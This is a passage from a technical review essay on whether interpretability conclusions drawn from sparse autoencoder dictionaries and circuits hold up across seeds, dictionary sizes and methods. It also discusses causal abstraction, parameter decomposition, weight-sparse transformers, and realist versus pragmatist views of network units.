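| Auxiliary latent, lowest score under controls | 0.854 | 0.715 | none found | 0.731 |
| Passed all controls | yes | no | – | no |
| Change in predicted error after removing the bright-clean latent | +0.310 | +0.193 | +0.295 | +0.612 |
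| Change after removing the auxiliary latent | −0.059 | −0.011 | – | −0.015 |
| Change after removing the whole auxiliary family | −0.085 | −0.089 | −0.093 | −0.091 |

The bright-clean role passed all the controls in three of the four dictionaries. The auxiliary role passed them only in seed 1, and the researchers found no auxiliary latent in seed 3. Because the main results use seed 1, someone who read only those results would think the two roles were equally well supported.

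Four dictionaries are too few to measure how often a role recurs. If each seed is an independent draw, the 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate is 19% to 99% for a role that passes in three of the four dictionaries, and 1% to 81% for a role that passes in one. The bright-clean role also failed only narrowly in the one dictionary where it failed.

The last three rows show how removing latents changed the second module's prediction. The changes are on a logarithmic scale, where +0.31 means multiplying the predicted error (plus one degree) by about 1.36. Removing the bright-clean latent raised the prediction in every dictionary, and by more than removing comparable latents did. The conclusion that this module relies on the latent's information therefore survives a change of dictionary, but the size of the effect varies, with a multiplier of 1.21 in one dictionary and 1.84 in another.

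The finding that the module uses auxiliary activity holds across dictionaries, but the claim that a particular latent carries it does not. Each of the four dictionaries had more than a hundred latents whose average activity rose fairly steadily with the share of auxiliary pulses. Removing all of these latents had nearly the same effect in every dictionary, while the effect of the single auxiliary latent varied fivefold.

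Grouping latents can also introduce errors. In one dictionary, the family of clean latents happened to include a latent on which the whole reconstruction depended, and removing the family changed the predicted direction by about 10 degrees. In the other three, removing the family changed almost nothing. Also, in one dictionary, two latents together supported the representation of bright events, while a single latent did this in the others.

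Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues have some evidence from methods that should fail in different ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most and has no sparsity penalty. Its tenth direction separated clean events from the rest with a score of 0.846, and auxiliary events from the rest with a score of 0.847. This supports the existence of an axis from clean, bright events to dim, noisy ones, but it doesn't support dividing that axis into two latents, because PCA captured both groups with one direction.

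They also trained four dictionaries to preserve the predicted direction. Two were trained only for this, and neither contained a bright-clean latent. The other two were also trained to reconstruct the activations, and each contained one, but removing it left the predicted direction unchanged. In the four original dictionaries, removing the latent also had little effect, changing the direction error by less than 0.05 degrees. So whether a dictionary contains the latent varies with the training target, but the conclusion that the direction module hardly depends on it held in every dictionary that had one.

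### Steady across networks or across dictionaries?

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) make a more striking claim of robustness in *PHYSSAE*. They studied small networks trained to solve differential equations, such as the heat equation. Each network takes a position and a time and returns the solution's value there. They trained three networks for each of six equations and three SAEs for each network, making 54 dictionaries.

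Dictionaries for the same network hardly matched. Under the best one-to-one pairing, the average decoder cosine was between 0.33 and 0.37, depending on the equation, and only 1–2% of latents had a match above 0.7. Yet Patil and colleagues report that a measure of localisation stayed steady across dictionaries. To compute this measure, they removed one latent's contribution, recorded how much the solution changed at each position and time, and found the smallest share of the domain that contained 80% of the total change. They conclude that this localisation is a property of the network's representation and not of any particular dictionary.

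But the steadiness they report is across *networks*. They encode activations for the interventions with only the first of each network's three SAEs, and they report no comparison of the measure across the three. Steadiness across networks is still some evidence, because each network has its own dictionary, and a measure that stays steady when both network and dictionary change probably doesn't depend much on the dictionary. It is also unclear how steady the measure was. The text gives a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the table it cites lists spreads of 0.11 to 0.33, which may include differences between physical concepts as well as between networks.

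Even a perfectly steady measure would leave open what made it steady. The researchers intervened just before the network's last step, which is linear. The change in the solution $u$ at position $x$ and time $t$ is therefore

$$\Delta u(x,t)=z_k(x,t)\,(W_{\text{out}}\,d_k)$$

where $z_k$ is the latent's coefficient, $d_k$ its decoder direction and $W_{\text{out}}$ the network's output weights. The part in brackets is the same everywhere, so the effect is localised exactly as far as the latent's own activity is. The sparsity penalty pushes every SAE towards latents that are active in few places. PCA has no such penalty, and its directions affected a larger share of the domain, 0.59 on average compared with 0.32. The SAEs may simply have agreed because they shared a loss, which is the objection that Levins's critics raised.

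Within each dictionary, Patil and colleagues took the localisation score of the latents that best tracked a physical quantity and subtracted the score of other latents with similar average activity. By their definition, a positive difference means the *other* latents were more localised. The difference was positive for four of the six equations, although Patil and colleagues count those four as successes in their text. Localisation therefore doesn't seem specific to latents with a physical meaning.

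### Smaller and larger dictionaries

Changing a dictionary's size tests a different kind of robustness. In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) trained SAEs with 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 latents on each layer of a six-layer transformer that generates molecules as text strings. For every latent in a smaller dictionary, they looked for the closest direction in a larger one.

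At layer 1, the average best cosine was 0.92 to 0.94, depending on the pair of sizes, and 72–82% of latents had a match above 0.9. At layer 5, the last layer, the average was 0.77 to 0.86, and only 27–53% of latents had such a match. Varadi and colleagues summarise this as high agreement in early layers, but the average at layer 0 was only 0.41 to 0.63. Random directions scored about 0.16. Varadi and colleagues matched latents only from smaller dictionaries to larger ones, so the results don't show how much a larger dictionary adds, and they didn't compare dictionaries trained with different seeds.

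Another experiment by Varadi and colleagues better tests whether a *conclusion* survives. The same molecule can be written starting from different atoms, so they encoded two written versions of each molecule and measured the overlap between the sets of active latents, where 1 means the sets were identical.

| Layer | 2,048 latents | 4,096 latents | 8,192 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
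| 1 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

They conclude that early layers represent atoms and bonds whatever the writing order, while deeper layers depend on the order. The results for layer 0 support this at every dictionary size. After layer 0, the overlap falls at each layer with the largest dictionary, but with the smallest it is lowest at layer 2 and then partly recovers. A researcher using the smallest dictionary would therefore conclude that layer 5 depends on the writing order less than layer 2 does, and one using the largest would conclude the opposite.

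As with GPT-2, larger dictionaries are generally better, but the difference at layer 5 is tiny. Replacing activations with reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.033 with the smallest dictionary and 0.031 with the largest, while the overlap fell from 0.60 to 0.22.

### Seven choices instead of one

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tests robustness on a much larger scale, though without dictionaries. The circuits consist of connections between GPT-2 Small's own attention heads and MLPs, and the task is the one where the model has to supply "Mary" rather than "John". Mahale asks whether two competent analysts with the same model and tool would write compatible statements about the model, as an audit under the EU's AI Act would require.

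The design varies seven choices that an analyst might defend:

- how to score connections during the search
- how to ablate them
- which altered inputs to use for comparison
- how to measure the circuit's performance
- the threshold that decides the circuit's size
- the wording of the prompts
- the seed, which here selects the sample of prompts

Every option came from published software, and Mahale registered the plan before the main run. One scoring method crashed on every run, leaving 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 produced a result.

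A fixed program, with no human or language model involved, turned each circuit into a short claim. The claim gave the part of the network where most of the circuit lay (early, middle or late layers) and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed. If $n_c$ of $N$ combinations give claim $c$, the chance that two randomly chosen combinations give different claims is the flip rate

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

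It came to 73.2%. The most common claim, that early layers contain a distributed mechanism, accounted for 41.1% of the results, and the next, that late layers contain a sparse mechanism, accounted for 28.5%. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

Standardising the performance measure, the most influential of the seven choices, still left a flip rate of 59.4%. Standardising the seed hardly changed the flip rate. In studies of dictionaries, a result can likewise look robust if researchers vary only the choice that matters least.

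Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. When Mahale removed size from the claims and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. The rate for random circuits in that comparison was 38.2%. The discovered circuits therefore contained information about the layers involved, but two analysts would still disagree more than a quarter of the time.

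All the combinations were defensible, but the circuits varied in quality. About a third had only 10 connections. Accuracy on the task rose with size from 51% to 95%, so the smallest circuits were barely better than a coin flip. The 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections all led to the same claim, so a stricter standard of quality would have removed much of the disagreement. But this agreement gives no reason to believe the claim, because circuits that large touch most of the network, and random circuits of the same size also agreed perfectly.

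Mahale tested one model on one task, and has registered a replication on Pythia-160M but not yet run it. The 73.2% is not an estimate for circuits built from dictionaries, but it does show that even a claim as vague as "early layers" or "late layers" can depend on the researcher's method.

### Sorting the claims

| Claim about | Does it survive? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The number of latents involved | No | One latent supported brightness in three neutrino dictionaries, and two did in the fourth |
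| A latent with a given name | Sometimes | The bright-clean role passed in three of four dictionaries, the auxiliary role in one |
| A single edge | Doubtful | Li recovered less than half of one seed's active graph from another's, but didn't follow individual named edges |
| The subspace involved | Partly | GPT-2's unstable latents occupy similar regions in different runs, though the regions are large |
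| Whether a later module uses certain information | Yes, in one network | Removing the bright-clean latent raised the predicted error with all four dictionaries |
| The layer where an effect arises | Untested across seeds | The molecular comparison gave different orderings of layers at different dictionary sizes |
| The coarse steps of a mechanism | Untested across seeds | Changing the type of transcoder changed the number of steps in the Copenhagen circuit |

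The evidence that less detailed claims are safer is uneven. The best-supported entry is whether a module uses some information, perhaps because an intervention tests this directly and several different latents can reveal the same dependence. Claims about layers are also coarse, but they held up less well in both the molecular transformer and Mahale's circuits.

Each dictionary covers only one layer. In the neutrino network, an SAE at layer 2 contained a latent for an event's depth in the detector, with a score of 0.986. At the last layer, the best score for depth was 0.598. But information about position could reach the last layer from other parts of the network's state, so finding a latent at layer 2 doesn't show that the network computes depth there.

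The gap at the bottom of the table is the most important, because people use "algorithm" to mean the steps of a mechanism. None of these studies rebuilt the circuit for a behaviour using each of several equally good dictionaries and compared the steps. Ameisen and colleagues came closest by comparing addition circuits in two different models.

A claim can also survive a change of dictionary because it is vague. For example, "some latents are related to the subject's grammatical number" would hold with almost any dictionary for a language model, including some that describe the network badly. Surviving the change therefore shows that a claim is robust only if the claim could have failed.

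### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond, a false positive much like the describable latents in random transformers.

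On this proposal, a researcher must declare three things: the questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and how to score a wrong answer. The questions can be about interventions, such as what the network would output if someone set a particular activation to zero. If the questions $q$ have distribution $\mu$, and $D$ measures the difference between an explanation's answer $E(q)$ and the network's answer $N(q)$, the explanation's average error is

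$$R(E)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\bigl[D\bigl(E(q),N(q)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Often no single explanation has the lowest error by a clear margin. Statisticians can then report the whole set of candidates that fit about as well as the best one:

$$S_\varepsilon=\{E:\ R(E)\le R_{\min}+\varepsilon\}$$

A conclusion is robust if it is true of every explanation in this set. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ defines "equally good". A strict tolerance for task accuracy, for example, would exclude Mahale's ten-connection circuits. The choice of questions matters as much, because two dictionaries may reconstruct activations equally well but differ in how well they predict the effects of interventions.

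The proposal also distinguishes two reasons explanations vary. Estimation error comes from limited data or the randomness of training, and better estimation can reduce it. Non-identifiability means incompatible explanations would fit equally well even with unlimited data. Retraining with new seeds mixes the two. Longer training can help separate them, since disagreement that remains once further training stops reducing it is less likely to be estimation error. For questions about behaviour or stored information, restricting the allowed explanations may reduce non-identifiability. If the network has several mechanisms that are each sufficient, more targeted interventions may help.

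*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, like Méloux and colleagues, can allow several explanations of a system if they help people predict and control it. But anyone claiming to have recovered the network's algorithm would still not know the steps on which those explanations disagree.

### What a study would do and what it would cost

No one can list every dictionary in the set, so a study would have to sample it. Combining the practices of these papers gives a workable procedure:

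1. Before training, write down the conclusion and a rule for deciding whether a dictionary supports it.
2. Choose what to vary, including the seed, the data order, the dictionary's size, its sparsity and the type of SAE or transcoder.
3. Set a minimum standard for reconstruction and for predicting interventions, and discard dictionaries that miss it.
4. Repeat the whole search in each remaining dictionary. Looking only for matches to the first dictionary's latents would miss a different set of latents that supports the same conclusion.
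5. Run the same analysis on a network with random weights and on random circuits of the same size.
6. Report how many dictionaries support the conclusion, how many contradict it and how many the study discarded.

Five seeds, two data orders, three sizes, three sparsity levels and two SAE types make 180 combinations for a single layer. Changing one choice at a time from a reference dictionary requires only 11 combinations, but misses problems that arise when two choices interact.

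Confidence in a conclusion also depends on how many seeds it is tested on. If it fails in a fraction $q$ of seeds, the chance that it holds in all $n$ randomly sampled seeds is $(1-q)^n$. If it holds in four out of four, the 95% upper confidence limit on $q$ is still 53%. Getting that limit below 10% takes 29 successes without a failure. This calculation applies only to seeds, because researchers don't choose dictionary sizes and types at random.

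This takes little compute for small networks. Patil and colleagues report that all their experiments, including 18 networks and 54 SAEs, took 1.2 hours on one graphics card, and they already had the dictionaries needed to measure localisation across SAE seeds. The 96 dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 show that a large sample is possible in a small language model too. Replacement models with millions of latents, like Ameisen and colleagues', take much more compute to retrain.

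Using more dictionaries also takes more human labour. Marks and colleagues' verb-agreement circuit had 86 nodes for people to interpret, so 11 dictionaries with circuits of that size would have 946 in total. Automatic descriptions could reduce the work, as could a rule like Hanna and Ameisen's for recognising planning latents. But researchers would also need to vary the rule, because a different definition of "planning" might change the answer even with the same dictionary.

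## Can two different dictionaries both describe the network's algorithm correctly?

Repeating a study with many dictionaries shows how often a conclusion recurs, but not how to interpret the conclusions that don't. Different descriptions of the same thing can both be accurate. For example, a street map and an underground map of the same city can both be right even though they have almost no lines in common. But the argument against circuits depends on the assumption that when two dictionaries give different circuits, at most one can be right.

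### Restatement, coarsening and disagreement

One explanation can restate another in different coordinates. A navigator can give a ship's position as latitude and longitude or as distance and bearing from a port, and either pair of numbers determines the other. Explanations related this way make the same predictions.

One explanation can also be a coarser version of another. "The heating is on" is coarser than a reading of the current through the heater, because you can work out from the reading whether the heating is on, but you can't work out the reading from the fact that the heating is on. The two explanations agree wherever the coarser one makes a prediction.

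Explanations are rivals only if they disagree, meaning that they predict different results for some input or intervention.

Dictionaries A and B for the coloured shapes can give equivalent or conflicting descriptions, depending on the activation. A has latents for red, blue, square and triangle, while B has one for each whole object. The table gives the colour and shape readouts from each dictionary's reconstruction.

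| Activation | Network | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, $r+s$ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Red square with red swapped for blue, $b+s$ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Red square with red removed, $s$ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| Red with no shape, $r$ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2/3, 1/3 |

On the four original inputs, each dictionary's coefficients can be calculated from the other's. A's red coefficient is the sum of B's two red-object coefficients divided by √2, and B's red-square coefficient is √2 times the product of A's coefficients for red and square. The dictionaries still agree after one colour is swapped for another, because the result is another of the four activations. An account that included only colour would be less detailed than one based on either dictionary.

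A and B make different predictions for $r$ alone, and A's is correct. They also disagree if someone removes the colour from an original input. B's researcher could limit the claim to the four objects, and then B would make no prediction about $r$ alone and wouldn't conflict with A. So whether two circuits conflict depends partly on how broadly researchers intend them to apply.

### What "the same algorithm" requires

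In his 1982 book *Vision*, David Marr separated what a system computes from how it computes it. A cash register, for example, computes sums, but it might add decimal digits from right to left and carry, or work in binary. Marr treated the choice of representation and algorithm as one level of description, with the function above it and the physical hardware below. In these terms, a predictive claim about a circuit concerns the function, and a mechanistic claim concerns the algorithm.

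*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) illustrates the difference with the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. One method sorts the list and compares it with 1, 2, …, 10. Another looks for duplicates, since ten numbers in that range with no duplicates must include them all. Both methods give the same answer for every list, but only the first produces a sorted list along the way. Two processes follow the same algorithm only if they have the same intermediate results and each result depends on the same earlier ones.

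Whether two algorithms count as the same also depends on how closely their steps must match. A program that sorts in ascending order and one that sorts in descending order both "sort and then check", but they differ in finer detail. Sun and Toneva therefore use the word "interpretation" for an algorithm described at a stated level of detail. They argue that comparing algorithms without fixing that level leads to pathological definitions of sameness.

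A and B need not be different algorithms, even though Marr grouped representation with algorithm. They are two ways of writing down the same activation, so choosing between them changes nothing in the network. A decimal register and a binary one, by contrast, hold different physical states.

### Several correct descriptions of one network

Causal abstraction is a precise test of whether an algorithm describes a network. Let $N_i(x)$ be the network's state on input $x$ under an intervention $i$. Let $\tau$ translate network states into values of the algorithm's variables, and let $\omega(i)$ be the matching intervention on the algorithm $H$. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

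$$\tau\bigl(N_i(x)\bigr)=H_{\omega(i)}(x)$$

for every input and every intervention in an agreed set. This is a commuting condition: intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

In the coloured-shapes network, suppose $H$ has one variable for colour and one for shape. If we start with a red square and replace $r$ with $b$ in the activation, the readouts become 0 and 1, which translate as "blue, square". We get the same result if we start with "red, square" in the algorithm and set its colour to blue.

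The same network passes this test for several algorithms. One tracks only colour. Another has a single four-valued variable for the object, and intervening on it means replacing the whole activation with another object's. All of these algorithms are correct, and they don't conflict because each covers only its own interventions. B's researcher can therefore make a true claim about whole objects, but would be wrong to add that the network can't read colour from an activation with no shape in it.

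The condition still excludes many descriptions. In the XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues studied, a neuron with values 0, 0.6 and 1.2 could be read as computing OR or AND, depending on the cutoff. The OR reading treats 0.6 and 1.2 as the same value, so swapping them should change nothing later in the network. The AND reading implies the same for 0 and 0.6. Both readings can be right about the same later step only if the neuron has no effect on it. If the neuron does affect that step, the swaps can rule out at least one reading.

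The condition is easy to meet at the extremes, though. Sun and Toneva note that a one-step description, "the network turns inputs into outputs", always meets it, as does a complete copy of the circuit. Sutter and colleagues show that almost any algorithm meets it if $\tau$ is unrestricted. A correct abstraction is therefore informative only if it includes intermediate steps and $\tau$ doesn't do the computation itself.

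### When two interpretations are equivalent

Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This is a stricter condition than both interpretations being true of one network. For example, "it tracks colour" and "it tracks colour and shape" can both be true of the coloured-shapes network, but a network that tracked only colour would implement only the first.

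Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva sample them. They take two networks and make variants of each by altering parts that play no role in the task. Then they check whether a network's hidden activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, where "closer" means that a linear map converts one set into the other with less error. If a network is closer to its own variant in a share $p$ of the comparisons, the score is

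$$1-|2p-1|$$

A score of 1 means that this comparison can't tell the two families apart, and 0 means that it always can.

They tested the score on six hand-written programs for the number-list task, four that sorted and two that counted, with 100 variants of each. Variants of the same program scored high. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with the counting programs. The score therefore reflected both the broad difference between sorting and counting and finer differences among the sorting programs.

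Sun and Toneva also compared language models on the task of completing a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". Earlier research had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The average scores for pairs within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 for pairs from different families. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

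The method doesn't require a description of either algorithm, but it still requires a circuit to determine which parts are safe to alter. It also compares networks, not two dictionaries for one network. Sun and Toneva's theorems imply that it is less informative about coarse interpretations, because networks that implement the same one can have very different activations.

### Looking for units in the weights

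Some researchers are realists about units. They think a network has its own units and that activations are the wrong place to look for them. The coloured-shapes example gives this view some support. The next layer's weights read the directions $r$ and $s$, which favours dictionary A. If they had read $r+s$ instead, a latent for red squares would have been appropriate, even though the activations were the same. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the general argument that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, it is natural to look for them there.

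Examining the weights might also resolve Lucius Bushnaq's example of the thousand animals. One part of the weights can read the elephant direction while another reads size, and the two don't have to be terms in a single sum for the activation.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this idea to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method, a form of parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a remainder:

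$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}+\Delta$$

Each piece, called a subcomponent, reads one direction $v_c$ and writes one direction $u_c$. A second network estimates how much each subcomponent matters at each token. Training favours decompositions with four properties:

- The subcomponents add up to the original weights.
- Few of them matter at any one token.
- Each is as simple as possible.
- The output stays the same when the ones that don't matter are switched off, fully or partly, in any combination.

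The last property is meant to rule out lookup tables. Suppose someone invents a separate piece for each training example that produces the right output for that example by itself. Switching off all the other pieces leaves the output intact, but leaving half of them on spoils it, because they add their own outputs. To enforce the property, Bushnaq and colleagues search during training for the combinations that damage the output most. Olah's transcoder, which gained a latent for one repeated data point, was not tested this way.

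The results suggest that the method removes one source of non-uniqueness, the choice of dictionary size. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with half, one, two and four times as many subcomponents as in their main run, and each run used about 6,500 to 7,000 of them. The transcoders they trained for comparison used nearly all their latents. But two runs could each use 7,000 subcomponents without using the same ones.

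The decomposition also only roughly meets its own conditions. With only the subcomponents that the second network rated above zero, the prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The model's predictions shifted by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, and by 40.2 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because an extensive search can exploit random interference between unused parts, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

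### Weight-based methods aren't unique either

Requiring the pieces to add up to the weights leaves a lot open. Consider a layer that copies a plane unchanged. Its matrix is the identity, and

$$I=e_1e_1^{\top}+e_2e_2^{\top}=q_1q_1^{\top}+q_2q_2^{\top}$$

for any two directions $q_1$ and $q_2$ of length one at right angles. If every input lies along $e_1$ or $e_2$, the first split is better because each input needs only one piece. If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle and later layers treat all angles alike, every split is equally good. This is the same ambiguity that lets an SAE's latents rotate.

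Grouping the two pieces into one component would remove this ambiguity, but researchers must choose how to group. Bushnaq and colleagues had a setting that traded the number of components against their complexity, but they didn't tune it carefully because most subcomponents were interpretable without grouping. Mayner's informal experiment, *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, kept the decomposition method fixed and changed only the measure of which subcomponents belong together. A measure based on which subcomponents were active together recovered the known mechanisms of a small network better than one based on output gradients, though Mayner had expected the opposite.

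Researchers must also choose how to measure simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled measure, so they limit each piece to reading one direction and writing to one direction, and penalise pieces that matter too often. Some pieces still seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along or against the direction they read.

Earlier versions were more sensitive to such choices. Apollo Research reported that the original method needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some mechanisms together, even in toy networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reports that the method had trouble finding the best components if the researcher allowed too many or too few to be active. The newer methods estimate each component's importance instead.

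Bushnaq and colleagues consider components with all four properties strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms, provided one accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. Realism about these mechanisms would be less plausible if well-trained decompositions kept finding different mechanisms that passed the same tests, or if each reasonable measure of simplicity led to different mechanisms.

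### Training networks that are easier to read

Another approach is to build networks whose own units are readable, which removes the need for a dictionary. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They were responding to the worry behind this debate, that circuits built in a learned dictionary may partly reflect the abstractions the researcher chose.

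For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with a similar prediction loss. Deleting a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

One circuit closes a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

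Gao and colleagues put a circuit for nested lists through a more demanding test. The circuit measures how deeply brackets are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close the list incorrectly. The full model did make this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. The circuit had therefore allowed the researchers to predict a failure on inputs they hadn't used to find it.

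*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models are individually interpretable, far more than in dense models. It also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

Using the network's own units removes the choice of dictionary, but the search for a small circuit could still have more than one answer. Gao and colleagues also removed some redundant parts by hand. A more serious limit is that weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt they will ever match the most capable models.

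To explain an existing dense model, researchers can train a sparse one alongside it, with an encoder and decoder at each layer to translate between the two. Each of these "bridges" can be seen as an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations. The explanation of the dense model therefore still depends on a learned dictionary, and training with a different seed could produce a different sparse model.

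### Choosing a dictionary for a purpose

Pragmatists don't need a network to have units of its own. Paulo and Belrose see feature discovery as a search for useful ways to divide activation space into categories, which one can then subdivide. On this view, two dictionaries can be like two library catalogues, one by author and one by subject. Someone who wants to know how the coloured-shapes network handles red on its own should use A, and someone who wants a short description of each training example might prefer B.

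Leask and colleagues give similar advice but are less sure of the philosophy. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete, and its units cannot be broken into smaller parts. They found no single dictionary size that produced such a set, so they recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist and encourage others to look for them with different methods.

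Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, object to the wholly pragmatic approach of judging a method only by its performance on measurable test tasks. Success on a test task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on that task but fail at the real goal. They cite classifiers built on SAE latents that stopped working when the data changed. Such failures are to be expected if the training data don't determine which latents should carry over to new data.

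A pragmatist can reply that working on new data is part of the dictionary's purpose, and test for it. Those tests help only with changes in the data that someone has anticipated. For other changes, the pragmatist needs a reason to expect the dictionary to keep working, and the obvious one is that it matches something in the network. Pragmatism would look less attractive if one decomposition were best for every task and stayed best on new data, because the choice of decomposition would no longer depend on the purpose.

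### Counting what all adequate descriptions share

On a middle view, the features that all adequate descriptions of a network share are real. Joshi and colleagues come close to this view, holding that evidence can narrow the explanations to a class but not distinguish between its members, and that identifiability is about "what structure or quantity is invariantly recoverable, not about what entities exist". Testing a conclusion across many dictionaries is one way to estimate what the members of that class share.

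How much two dictionaries need to share depends on the task. According to Joshi and colleagues, linear classification of two groups remains possible after any reversible linear mixing of the latents, because some linear boundary will still separate the groups. Steering a model towards a concept may require only the right group of directions, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual units. Two dictionaries that divide the same subspace differently could therefore be interchangeable for steering but not for editing.

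The class of adequate descriptions also depends on the available experiments. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, two circuits that agree on every current test may give different results under a new kind of intervention. If researchers can then rule one out, fewer adequate descriptions remain, and these may have more in common.

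Coarser descriptions are a difficulty for this view because including them reduces what all the descriptions share. A colour-only account of the coloured shapes is correct, but it shares nothing about shape with a fuller account. If the one-step description of a network also counts as adequate, the descriptions share only the function from inputs to outputs. People who hold the middle view therefore have to fix a level of detail before they compare descriptions, which is a choice about the explanation rather than a fact about the network.

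The view would be hard to defend if the adequate descriptions of a network that include intermediate steps had no steps in common. Méloux and colleagues' result on a small XOR network suggests this may happen, because both algorithms they tested passed every swap test.
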